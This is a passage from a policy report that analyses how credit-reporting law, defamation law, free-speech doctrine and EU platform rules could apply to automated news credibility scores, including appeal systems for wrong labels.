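The Act remains in force, but federal enforcement is much weaker. In February 2025, after the change of administration, the CFPB's new acting director ordered a stop to nearly all of its work. Goodwin, a law firm, counted four public enforcement actions over credit reporting and related services in 2025, and six that the CFPB dropped. A CFPB lawsuit against Experian over its handling of disputes is still active.

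Equifax is the exception. Days before the change of administration, it agreed to pay $15 million and reform its dispute process under a binding order with years of oversight. ProPublica later found that Experian, which had resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024, resolved less than 1% that way in 2025. TransUnion's rate roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax's favourable resolutions mostly kept pace with the growing number of complaints.

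The CFPB disputes that consumers are worse off, pointing out that the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up about 60% from 1.3 million in 2024. But complaints of all kinds to the CFPB more than doubled over the same period, so the share that got relief very probably fell. The CFPB's better argument is that the bureaus defined "relief" differently, so their rates can't safely be compared. Even so, a change of definition is unlikely to explain why one company's relief rate fell from 20% to under 1% while the rate at the company under a court-enforceable order held steady.

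On 24 June 2026 the CFPB announced changes to its complaint system (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, 2026). People who create an account must now verify an email address and a mobile number, and are instructed in a notice to use up their dispute rights with the bureaus before complaining. By September, Gerstner (2026), in *The CFPB Has New Rules for You to Make Complaints*, was warning readers about the extra steps. Requiring a dispute before a complaint follows the Act, but it is hard to enforce. About 90% of complainants say they have already disputed the problem. Equifax's records confirmed this for about 37% of complaints and TransUnion's for about 30%, while Experian's records showed a prior dispute even more often than consumers reported one.

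Anyone copying the Act should also set up a similar regulator, because the wording of the 30-day rule was the same in 2024 and 2025, but the results at Experian and TransUnion were very different in the two years.

### Who can sue over an error

Two Supreme Court decisions limit the lawsuits that might fill the gap. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a people-search website had described Thomas Robins as affluent, married, in his fifties and with a graduate degree. He was 29, and none of this was true (Fortune, 2016). The Court voted 6 to 2 to send the case back because the lower court hadn't asked whether the errors caused him a "concrete" harm. A wrong zip code alone would not be enough, according to Winston & Strawn's summary of the ruling. The lower court later decided that Robins could sue.

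The second case began when a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report flagged him as a possible match with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of flag. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that 1,853 of them could sue over TransUnion's careless procedures, because it had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because their flags had stayed in TransUnion's files during the relevant period.

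The Supreme Court asks whether a harm resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised, and in this case it used defamation as the comparison. Nobody can win a defamation case over an insulting letter that was never sent. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, notes that the Court had "no trouble" finding harm once a business had received the report.

A public credibility label meets this test more easily because other people see it by definition. But a rated party has to prove that someone saw the score, which is nearly impossible with a tool like FakeZero that runs entirely inside the reader's browser. Even if Congress gave creators a right to an accurate score, a federal court might turn away anyone who couldn't show that a reader had seen an inaccurate one.

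### The European approach

European law depends less on the type of file than on how a score affects a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires the decision or the person has consented, but even then the person can ask for a human to review the decision, give their side and contest the result.

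This left a gap for companies that produce scores but don't act on them. In case C-634/21, a bank rejected a loan applicant after SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau, gave the applicant a low score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights, arguing that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would have to explain a score without having the information to do so, while the company that produced it would have no duty to explain it.

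In a later case, C-203/22, the Court settled what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, since few people could understand it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

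The EU's AI Act has also banned certain kinds of social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers public and private AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment that is either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or out of proportion to the behaviour. Ratings that serve a specific lawful purpose remain legal, so ordinary credit scoring can continue.

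### Which rules would carry over

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act would not apply to most current credibility scores. It protects consumers, whom it defines as individuals, so a newspaper company has no rights under it. It also covers only reports that people use, or expect to use, to decide who is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or something similar. A reader who sees 15/100 beside a TASS story and skips it is not making that kind of decision.

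Nor should anyone want to apply the whole Act to credibility scores; its individual rules are more useful. A bureau may give a report only to someone with a purpose listed in the law, and must check that the purpose is genuine. A score that every phone displays to every passer-by would break this rule, because people could see it without needing a listed purpose.

| Rule for credit files | Equivalent for a credibility score | Carries over? |
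|---|---|---|
| See your file and its sources | Rated party sees the score, evidence, date and scorer | Yes |
| Up to four reasons for a low score | Main reasons for a low score, in order | Yes |
| Reasonable procedures for accuracy | Regular testing and published error rates | Yes |
| Notice after a refusal | Notice when a low score first appears | If changed |
| Recheck within 30 days | Recheck within hours or days for a news item | If changed |
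| Delete what nobody can verify | Delete unsupported facts and verdicts with no evidence | In part |
| Duties on furnishers | Duties on the lists and fact-checkers behind a score | In part |
| Statement of dispute | Short reply from the rated party, one tap away | Yes |
| Fixed damages for wilful breaches | Same, for every wrong label | Probably not |

The notice rules need the biggest change. A lender makes one decision about a known applicant and can write to her, but readers make thousands of small decisions and owe the publisher nothing, so the duty to notify has to fall on the scorer. The Act already contains a better rule to copy than the refusal letter. A bank that reports a late payment to a national bureau must notify the customer beforehand or within 30 days, even if no one ever refuses her a loan. NewsGuard goes further by asking for comment before it publishes a low rating. A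 service that rates millions of posts can't wait for comment on each one, but it could automatically notify authors who have left an address.

Speed also matters more for credibility scores than for credit reports. A thirty-day deadline for correcting errors is tolerable for a mortgage, but it is close to useless for a news story because most of its readers see it within a day or two. The deadline is reasonable for a rating of a whole site, which may last for years. Devices could repair the damage from errors better than credit bureaus do. A bureau tells past recipients about a correction only if the consumer asks and names them, whereas a phone could keep a private list of the labels it had shown and quietly correct the wrong ones.

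Verification is the hardest part of credit-reporting law to transfer. A document can show whether Sheppard signed for the loan, and credit law avoids questions that paperwork can't settle. In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), a federal appeals court in New York refused to hold Experian liable for listing a student loan that a borrower thought his bankruptcy had cancelled, because whether it had depended on an unsettled point of law. The same court held that year, in *Sessa v. Trans Union*, that an inaccuracy must be "objectively and readily verifiable". Most disputed news claims would fail this test, because professional fact-checkers often disagree about the same post.

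Deleting whatever can't be verified would also help dishonest publishers. A hoax site could dispute every label, and a scorer can rarely prove that a secret plot doesn't exist. Under a better rule, the scorer would have to produce its evidence but not settle the argument. Labels with no recorded evidence should be removed, including most of Grok's early-2026 verdicts on X, which cited no source. Labels that cite solid evidence should stay, with the publisher's reply attached.

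People can check the facts that go into a score much as they check a debt. Anyone can open a site's page to see whether it names its owner. The mismatch between CRED-1's paper and its released file, which turned The Advocate red, is a clerical error that a reinvestigation would find in minutes. But whether a site "handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly", one of NewsGuard's criteria, is a judgement. The publisher should be able to see the examples behind it and respond to them, but no third party can certify the result.

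Scores also need something like the furnisher rules. CRED-1 takes its entries from other lists, so if a publisher got an error corrected only in CRED-1, the next update could bring it back. Under the Act, a furnisher that finds an error has to tell every national bureau it reported to, and a deleted entry can't come back unless the furnisher certifies that it is accurate. Both rules would work for lists of websites, but they make less sense for a language model, whose "furnishers" are the publishers of millions of web pages who don't know they are supplying anything.

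Fixed damages probably should not carry over to credibility scores. Ramirez's jury awarded his class more than $60 million, later reduced to about $40 million, over one crude flag. Liability on that scale would shut down a free list run by three researchers and leave the field to the biggest companies. A scorer that faces lawsuits from only one side would also stop labelling anyone rich enough to sue. A verdict on a public claim is also closer to speech than a confidential report to a bank is, and US courts may not allow a government to penalise it in the same way, which the next section discusses.

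The bargain in section 1681h(e) looks attractive because a similar law could protect scorers from defamation suits if they opened their files, notified the people they rated and rechecked disputed entries, and the government would never have to decide whether any score was right. But American scorers would gain little from it, since they already have strong defences against such suits, particularly when they publish opinions about well-known people. Scorers would gain much more in countries where defamation claims are easier to win.

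Lenders eventually learn who repaid, and they lose money if they rely on bad credit scores. The accuracy of a credit score is therefore measurable, and its main customers care about it. No law can create the same feedback for credibility scores, whose readers usually never find out that they trusted a wrong label. So the duty to follow reasonable procedures has to require more for credibility scores than it does for credit reports, and should include regular tests against claims whose truth has since become clear.

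### When the score names a person

The analysis changes somewhat if the score rates a named creator instead of a website. The Act's list of subjects includes a person's "character" and "general reputation", which would easily cover a number for how truthful someone is. But the Act's coverage also depends on purpose, so it doesn't apply if a company displays the number only to help readers. If the company sells the same number to employers for hiring, it probably becomes a consumer reporting agency, with all the duties above.

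The FTC has checked whether companies cross this line. According to Mithal, its staff posed as buyers to see whether dozens of information brokers would sell data for hiring, lending or insurance, and sent warnings to ten that seemed willing. The FTC sent similar letters to six websites that shared tenants' rental histories with landlords. A scorer that wants to stay outside the Act should therefore forbid these uses in its contracts and enforce the ban. Otherwise, creators may lose work over a score they can't challenge.

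The Act also has stricter rules for reports on character that rely on interviews with neighbours or associates, and these seem the best fit. An agency can't include a damaging remark from an interview unless it has tried to confirm it with another independent source, or the speaker is the best source available. After three months, it can't reuse the remark in a new report without checking it again. Equivalent rules for creators would prevent user complaints alone from ever lowering a score, and would make old accusations expire unless someone verified them again. Both rules would limit pile-ons by a creator's enemies.

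A named creator has much more protection in Europe. A score about an identifiable person is personal data, so she can see it and ask for inaccurate facts to be corrected, subject to exemptions that protect journalism. If a platform cuts off her advertising money largely because of an outside company's score, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the scoring company has itself made an automated decision and that she can demand a human review from it. She could also expect the kind of explanation the Austrian customer won. It might tell her, for example, that correcting two articles would have raised her score from 55 to 70. If the only effect is that readers see the score and leave, it is much less clear that anyone has made a "decision" about her, and no court has ruled on the question.

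The social scoring ban would rarely apply to a label beside a person's own posts, because the score and its effects occur in the same setting. It could well apply if an insurer or a landlord used the score against that person.

Under these protections, a freelance writer with a newsletter would have rights that a three-person local paper lacks because the paper is a company, even though the same wrong label could ruin either of them. Legislators who borrow from credit law should let any person or company that is scored see and dispute the score, but reserve the tougher limits on reuse for scores of individuals.

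## Can a publisher sue over a label, and can a government regulate one?

A publisher with a bad credibility score has no right to a recheck like the one consumers have for credit reports, so it has to rely on defamation law, which lets people and companies sue over false statements that damage their reputations. Four well-known American suits over ratings and fact-checks all failed before trial. The free-speech rules that defeated them also limit what a legislature could require of scorers.

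### What a rated party has to prove

Defamation law covers statements of fact, so it doesn't reach a reviewer who calls a newspaper dull. But since *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a speaker can't avoid liability just by putting "in my opinion" in front of an accusation, because an opinion can imply facts. American courts ask whether the statement is provably true or false, and whether the speaker disclosed the facts behind it. If those facts are accurate, readers can judge the conclusion for themselves, and the First Amendment usually protects it.

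A public figure must also prove "actual malice", which *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) defined as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Commentators and news sites usually count as public figures on the subjects they cover, so they can't win a lawsuit over a fact-checker's honest mistake. A private person generally has to prove only carelessness.

Trade libel, a related claim, covers false statements about the quality of a product. It fits a complaint about one article better than defamation does, but the plaintiff normally has to show a specific financial loss. Few publishers could trace lost readers to one label, especially when it appears only on readers' own devices.

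### Why the label-writers won

In March 2022 NewsGuard asked Consortium News, an American site founded in 1995, why it had published "false content" about Ukraine. NewsGuard's review called the site "anti-US" and said it "publishes false information". The site sued, complaining among other things that NewsGuard's warning appeared beside more than 20,000 articles and videos when NewsGuard had faulted six. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in March 2025, ruling that the reviews were protected opinion, as Maher (2025) reports in *NewsGuard wins free speech ruling in battle with Roger Waters-backed publisher*. Lauria (2025), the site's editor, gives a slightly different reason in *Consortium News’ Suit Against NewsGuard & the USG*, saying the site hadn't established that NewsGuard said anything false about it.

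The Northern District of California explained the reasoning in more detail in *Stossel v. Meta Platforms* (2022). John Stossel, a journalist with over a million Facebook followers, posted a video arguing that bad policy was the biggest cause of California's 2020 forest fires. Facebook added a "Missing Context" label that linked to an article by Science Feedback, one of its fact-checkers. The article rated as misleading the claim that poor management, "not climate change", had caused the fires. Stossel said he had never claimed that, and his video did say that climate change had made things worse. A second video got a "Partly False" label. He said his advertising income then fell from about $10,000 a month to about $5,500.

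The judge held that the fact-checker had interpreted what the video meant, as a book reviewer might, and that "Partly False" was a subjective judgement too. Calling the verdict a "fact-check" didn't make it a statement of fact. The linked articles explained the verdicts at length, and Stossel hadn't identified a false statement in either.

This result is odd for readers, who see "Partly False" and reasonably suppose that somebody has established a fact. Stossel objected that Facebook told the public its partners were checking accuracy but told the court they were expressing views. The judge found no legal authority requiring a scorer to mark its labels as opinion. Under the decision, though, a scorer that published its reasons would have a stronger defence than one that showed only a red mark.

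The Delaware Superior Court reached the same outcome in *Owens v. Lead Stories* (2021), but did so by examining whether the fact-check was accurate. Candace Owens, a conservative commentator, had posted that American officials were overstating Covid-19 deaths, citing a British pathologist. The fact-checking company Lead Stories labeled the post "False" and "Hoax Alert". The judge read the pathologist's article and found that it concerned British methods and stressed that countries count deaths differently. Owens had also contradicted herself, naming obesity as America's biggest killer in the post and heart disease in a tweet attached to it. She therefore had no plausible claim that "False" was untrue. The judge treated "Hoax Alert" as exaggeration that no reader would take as an accusation of deliberate lying.

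Owens also sued the publisher of USA Today, which had checked her figures on flu deaths. She argued that both fact-checkers had wrongly interfered with her advertising contract with Facebook, which suspended her from running ads after repeated "false" ratings. The judge agreed that the law can protect such a contract even when Facebook is free to end it. But he held that speech protected by the First Amendment can't count as "improper" interference, because otherwise plaintiffs could avoid the limits on defamation claims by bringing the same complaint under another name. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in *Owens v. Lead Stories* (2022).

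In one preliminary ruling, the judge held that Owens could sue Lead Stories in Delaware because Facebook displayed the company's labels there, even though the company had no office or staff in the state. A small scorer that supplies a phone maker could face suits in many states on this reasoning.

Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group founded by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., sued Meta after Facebook labelled its posts false, disabled its donation button and barred it from buying ads. The group argued that Facebook had violated the First Amendment by censoring on the government's behalf. In *Children's Health Defense v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the Ninth Circuit majority rejected this claim because the First Amendment restrains governments, and Meta had applied its own policy without a government order or threat. One judge dissented in part because he thought Meta's dealings with officials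 over vaccine posts might be enough for the group to seek an injunction. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025, according to Sherman (2025).

The group also argued that the labels were false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal law that lets businesses sue over misleading commercial claims. The court replied that a label on a post doesn't propose a sale. Finally, the group alleged that the labels were part of a fraud that diverted donations to the fact-checkers. The court thought it implausible that anyone about to give to an anti-vaccine group would see the warning and give to a fact-checker instead.

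Losing a lawsuit is also expensive. Lauria says Consortium News paid $65,000 towards NewsGuard's legal fees. California's "anti-SLAPP" law lets defendants end weak suits over public speech early and claim their costs. Eric Goldman's blog post *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations* (2022) predicted that Stossel would owe Facebook tens of thousands of dollars. These rules protect small scorers from rich plaintiffs but also deter small newspapers with good cases.

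### When a label counts as a fact

Enigma, which sells security software, had more success suing its rival Malwarebytes. From October 2016, Malwarebytes flagged Enigma's programs as "malicious", "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs" on customers' computers. Enigma said this was retaliation for a lawsuit it had filed against a Malwarebytes affiliate. The trial court dismissed the case because it considered the flags opinion, but the Ninth Circuit revived most of it in *Enigma Software Group USA v. Malwarebytes* (2023).

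The majority reasoned that a program either contains malicious files or doesn't, so whether it is malware is a "binary determination" based on "falsifiable criteria", and customers will take a security company's answer as a factual finding. It considered "potentially unwanted" too vague to test. The dissenting judge thought that "threat" and "malicious" described points on a spectrum with no verifiable line between them, and warned that security companies would now hesitate to flag anything. Goldman, a law professor who had supported Malwarebytes in an earlier round, criticized the ruling in a post titled *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*.

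The ruling let Enigma continue its suit but did not find that the flags were false. According to *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* (2024), Malwarebytes then argued in the trial court that it had told customers what "threat" meant and how it decided what counted as one. This argument uses the same disclosed-facts rule as Stossel, although few customers read the definitions.

A credibility label resembles both cases. Like Malwarebytes's flag, it appears unasked, in software that the user expects to be right. But "unreliable" lacks the settled definition that "malware" has. Malwarebytes also competed directly with the company whose software it flagged, so it stood to gain customers from its flags. The Lanham Act doesn't require direct competition, as the Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), but it does require a misleading statement in commercial advertising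 or promotion that harmed the plaintiff's business. A university's free browser extension isn't advertising anything when it gives a newspaper a low score. A phone maker that runs its own news service is closer to Malwarebytes's position.

Suppose a phone marks an article "78% likely false". If the scorer is calibrated, about 22% of articles with that label will be true. The publisher of a true article could prove every word of it and still not prove the label wrong, because a 78% score is consistent with the article being true. A label that just said "false" would be easier to challenge. A court following the Delaware judge would ask whether the article was accurate, and one following the Californian judge would ask whether the scorer had shown its reasons.

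A label of "78% likely false" implies one checkable claim, that about 78% of the articles the scorer labels this way are false. If only 400 of 1,000 such articles turned out to be false, the figure would be wrong. But no single publisher could show this without the scorer's records. The claim is also about the scorer, so it would not meet the requirement that a defamatory statement be about the person suing. A regulator could use the evidence more easily than a publisher.

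An American court would probably treat the bare percentage as opinion, though no court in these cases had to rule on one. An explanation carries more legal risk, because a statement such as "the reporter invented this quotation" is a factual accusation that is either true or false. Readers need explanations to check a score, but a company worried about lawsuits might show only the number.

### When the company's own model writes the verdict

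Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, brought the first such case to reach judgment in the United States. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly replied that Walters had been accused of embezzling money. The journalist soon discovered the error and published nothing. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI. The judge found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and its statement that it couldn't open the journalist's link. The judge also found that Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice and had suffered no loss. Finally, the judge rejected the argument that releasing a product known to make mistakes is negligent in itself.

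A company that provided a default credibility score would lose some of those defences. The score is meant to be believed, and the survey experiments described earlier suggest that people would believe it even when it was wrong. A red banner would also weaken any small print saying that verdicts may be mistaken. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has stronger facts than Walters did. It sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview wrongly said that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and it says customers cancelled contracts as a result.

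Actual malice remains the biggest obstacle for public figures who sue, because a model has no state of mind and no employee sees the verdict before the reader does. But if a publisher sends the company proof that a label is wrong and the company leaves it up, a court could find that someone there knew it was false. An easy way to report mistakes is fair to publishers, but it therefore creates legal risk for the scorer. A safe harbour for companies that correct errors promptly would remove this reason to make complaining difficult.

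German law is stricter. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim that the campaign group Campact was funded with public money. The court treated the chatbot's post as the company's own statement.

The other American defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under one part, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from another provider. Another part protects a service that acts in good faith to restrict access to material it finds objectionable. An earlier 2019 ruling in Enigma's case held that this second protection doesn't cover blocking meant to hurt a competitor.

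Whom a publisher can sue over a label depends on who wrote it. If a browser shows NewsGuard's score, NewsGuard is the author, so a suit against the browser's maker should fail even if one against NewsGuard could go ahead. If the maker's own model writes the verdict, the maker looks like the author, because Section 230 counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. The law's two original sponsors have said they didn't mean it to cover what generative AI writes. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 against Walters, so his case left the point undecided.

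The immunity protects X when it hosts a Community Note written by a volunteer, because the note is somebody else's speech. But about half of the notes displayed in June 2026 came from X's own bot, and X would struggle to argue that those came from "another" provider. The immunity also gives phone makers a reason to buy ratings from a separate company instead of producing their own, which would at least give publishers someone other than the phone maker to argue with.

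### What a legislature could require

In the United States, the main precedent on regulating scorers is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 to stop large platforms from discriminating against users' views. Florida's definition of "censor" included adding a note to a user's post. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered the laws' full range. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects, ranks and labels other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

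Justice Barrett also questioned whether a person with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a company's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool decides what counts as hateful. The same question applies to a phone maker that asks a model to mark whatever is "unreliable". If nobody at the company holds the view that the label expresses, its free speech claim looks weaker, although the company could answer that it chose the model, the sources and the threshold.

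Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so. Under that ruling, governments can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule serves a reasonable purpose and isn't unduly burdensome.

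California required large platforms to report how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they enforced their rules. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because the reports would reveal a company's opinions on contested subjects. California dropped the requirements in a settlement the next year.

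Zauderer's rule applies to commercial speech, and the court in the Children's Health Defense case held that labels aren't commercial speech. The reasoning that protects a fact-checker from a false-advertising claim therefore makes it harder for a government to require disclosures on the label itself. A rule about how a company sells or describes its scoring product is more likely to survive a court challenge. The table roughly ranks the kinds of rule by their chance of surviving one.

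| Possible rule | Chance in US courts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish who makes the score, when it last changed and how it did in tests | Fair to good | Facts about a product, as in Zauderer |
| Publish definitions of "misinformation" and similar terms | Poor | X Corp. v. Bonta |
| Notify the rated party | Fair if automatic and brief | Depends on the burden |
| Carry the rated party's reply | Poor | Forces a scorer to publish its critic |
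| Make every score accurate | Poor | A court or agency would have to rule on the news |
| Be politically neutral | Very poor | Moody v. NetChoice |

Before *Moody*, the federal appeals courts disagreed about notice requirements. The court covering Florida thought that requiring a "thorough rationale" for every moderation decision would burden platforms so heavily that they would moderate less, while the court covering Texas accepted a lighter duty to explain removals. A scorer could give notice at very little cost by sending an automatic message to the site's listed address with the score and a link to the evidence. A right of reply is harder to require. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates space in newspapers to answer attacks. Congress could still offer scorers a benefit for granting a right of reply, such as the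 protection from lawsuits that credit bureaus received, because a scorer could refuse the deal.

An accuracy duty would be much safer if it covered only what companies claim for their products. In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In tests, it was 53% accurate on general text. The FTC had to decide only whether Workado had evidence for its claim, not whether a person had written any particular essay. A phone maker that advertised its truth score as 95% accurate would likewise need evidence, but the duty wouldn't apply if it made no accuracy claim.

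### The European contrast

The EU regulates the procedure platforms must follow. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms must give reasons when they remove or demote a user's post, and offer an appeal (see the next section). Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act adds a protection for news outlets. Before a very large platform restricts a recognised media outlet's content for breaking its terms, it generally has to explain why and give the outlet 24 hours to reply. An American court would probably strike down or narrow similar notice and reply rules.

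Neither law was written for device scores. The Digital Services Act's list of restrictions does not include labels that leave a post's reach unchanged, so a publisher might get reasons for a demotion but not for a red mark beside its name. Both laws also apply mainly to services that host or distribute other people's content. A browser that adds a score to a page it only displays is probably not covered, even if the same company's app store is.

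### Should a default score be treated differently?

A credibility score is criticism, and a free press must be able to publish criticism without permission. The law already takes this view of other ratings. The Delaware judge relied on a 1999 decision in favour of Moody's, the bond-rating company, over an unfavourable article about a school district's bonds. Wrong scores do harm, but a reader who distrusts NewsGuard can uninstall it. Any official with power over scorers can also use that power against those he dislikes. In its lawsuit against the FTC, NewsGuard objects that the agency made a merging advertising group agree not to use ratings that reflect "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting". A duty of accuracy or balance would give such an agency a permanent reason to ask how each score was reached.

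That last point is much weaker for a score that is on by default. The user didn't pick the scorer and may not know its name or how to change it. When the Ninth Circuit let Facebook's labels stand, it said that checks on a platform's choices have to come from competition, and that if competition is inadequate, the remedy may be antitrust law or legislation. Two companies, Apple and Google, make the operating systems on nearly all phones. If both shipped a default score, a publisher that was scored wrongly would have few ways to reach readers through a rival with a better scorer.

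American law has a precedent for regulating such a bottleneck. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994 and 1997), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. Cable operators controlled what entered each subscriber's home, and the law aimed to preserve competition without favouring any message. The comparison isn't perfect, because a cable channel takes up space and a credibility label comments on what the user is already reading. But it suggests that a legislature should leave the verdicts alone and regulate whether the score starts on or off, how easily a user can replace it, and whether rival scorers get the same access to the screen. Such rules would not require any official to decide whether a story was true.

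## How would an appeal work when software makes millions of ratings?

A publisher that can't win a lawsuit over a wrong score can still ask the scorer to change it. Appeals of this kind already exist for news ratings, fact-checks, browser warnings and removed posts. They vary widely in who decides and how quickly, and none was designed for a score that a phone calculates by itself.

### Asking the scorer to reconsider

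NewsGuard seeks a publisher's comments before it marks a site down, and the publisher can dispute the rating afterwards. In January 2019, British newspapers noticed that Microsoft's Edge browser for phones was showing a NewsGuard warning on MailOnline, the *Daily Mail*'s website. An executive of the site contacted NewsGuard, which changed the rating from red to green within about a week. NewsGuard was reviewing its own rating, but its staff could consider the objection properly because they rate thousands of websites rather than millions of posts. MailOnline also had the advantage of being one of the most widely read news sites in the world.

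Under Meta's former US programme, a publisher could write to the organisation that had issued a fact-check to dispute the rating, or correct the post and ask for a new one. Meta asked its fact-checking partners to answer simple requests in about a day and harder ones in a few days. The label stayed on in the meantime, and the fact-checker who had made the rating also decided the appeal.

### Warnings in the browser

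Google Safe Browsing is the closest precedent for a default credibility score, because its warnings appear by default in Chrome, Firefox and other browsers. Only the owner of a flagged site can request a review, after proving ownership through Search Console, Google's service for people who run websites. Google's *Security issues report* shows the owner what kind of problem Google found and a sample of the affected pages. The owner fixes the problem and submits a review request describing the fix, and Google emails its decision.

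web.dev's *Request a review*, a guide from Google's site for developers, gives the waiting times. Phishing reviews take about a day, malware reviews a few days, and reviews of sites that hackers have filled with spam up to several weeks. If Google finds the site clean, the warnings disappear within 72 hours.

Google's review procedure is mostly for sites that were correctly flagged. Google asks site owners what they repaired, and an owner who requests another review before fixing the problem may wait longer the next time. Google says owners of sites that switch between safe and dangerous behaviour can't request another review for 30 days. It has a separate form for pages it has wrongly flagged for phishing.

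*Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025) describes a mistaken warning about Immich, an open-source photo program that people run on their own servers. In October 2025, browsers began blocking every site on one of the project's domains because Google had objected to some internal test pages. The team had nothing to fix, so it wrote in the review form that the pages were its own, and Google lifted the warning a day or two later. When the team next created a test page, Google flagged the whole domain again. The appeal had removed one warning but not its cause, so the team decided to move its test pages to a different domain.

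Apple's Safari gives site owners less information to use in an appeal. *Possible increase in false positive “Fraudulent Website Warning” detections in Safari (2026)*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, includes reports from two owners of new websites whose visitors saw fraud warnings in Safari but not in other browsers. Safari gave no reason. One owner found that Safari keeps separate lists of dangerous sites from Google and from Apple, which would explain why Google's tools showed nothing wrong. A contributor then noticed that both owners rented servers from a Russian hosting company under US sanctions. If that was the cause, the warnings might have been deliberate, and one sentence of explanation would have saved the owners weeks of checking certificates. In *Safari "Deceptive Website" warning persists after hosting migration* (2026), another owner says he asked Apple for a review on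 20 July and again on 11 August and received no acknowledgement. All these owners have an interest in looking innocent, but when Apple doesn't reply, honest owners are treated the same as dishonest ones.

### Reasons, complaints and outside referees in Europe

The most developed appeal rules are in the EU's Digital Services Act (adopted text published by the Council of the European Union). They cover users of online platforms.

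Article 17 requires a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when a service that stores users' content removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments or suspends an account. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, any use of automation, and the ways to appeal.

Article 20 requires platforms to run a free complaints system, open for at least six months after each decision. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Platforms can't decide complaints by software alone, and qualified staff have to supervise. Small companies are exempt from this article and the next.

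Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision isn't binding. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users of the complaints systems appealed against 165 million moderation decisions in about two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Users chose which decisions to challenge, so the 30% reversal rate isn't necessarily the error rate for all moderation decisions.

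Outside bodies handle far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible. The Centre made about 10,300 decisions, after an average of 65 days. In 72% of them, the platform never sent the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. It could examine the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those.

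Hate speech accounts for most of those disagreements. The figures on misinformation, the subject closest to a credibility score, look quite different:

| Cases in which the Centre saw the content | Decisions | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 2,907 | 59% |
| Alleged hate speech left up | 1,433 | 70% |
| Alleged misinformation left up | 310 | 31% |
| Misinformation removed | 12 | 0% |

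The Centre's reviewers ask whether a platform followed its own policies, with some regard to human rights. Those policies ban only certain falsehoods, so a post can be false and still be allowed. This may be why platforms win more of these cases. A reviewer of credibility scores would have to decide whether the label was right, which is harder.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares several of the nine certified bodies. The writers work either for User Rights, a body in Berlin, or for a company that sells moderation software, so they have a stake in the system. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. But where the platform should have supplied the restricted content, User Rights decided 66% of cases on missing information, nearly always in the user's favour. The 84.4% therefore partly measures how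 often platforms fail to reply.

Winning an appeal often changes nothing. At the appeals body User Rights, the final outcome matched its recommendation in nearly 90% of cases about TikTok but only about 13% of those about Meta. In March 2026, a media charity complained to Appeals Centre Europe about a TikTok video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

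### Would these rules cover a label on a phone?

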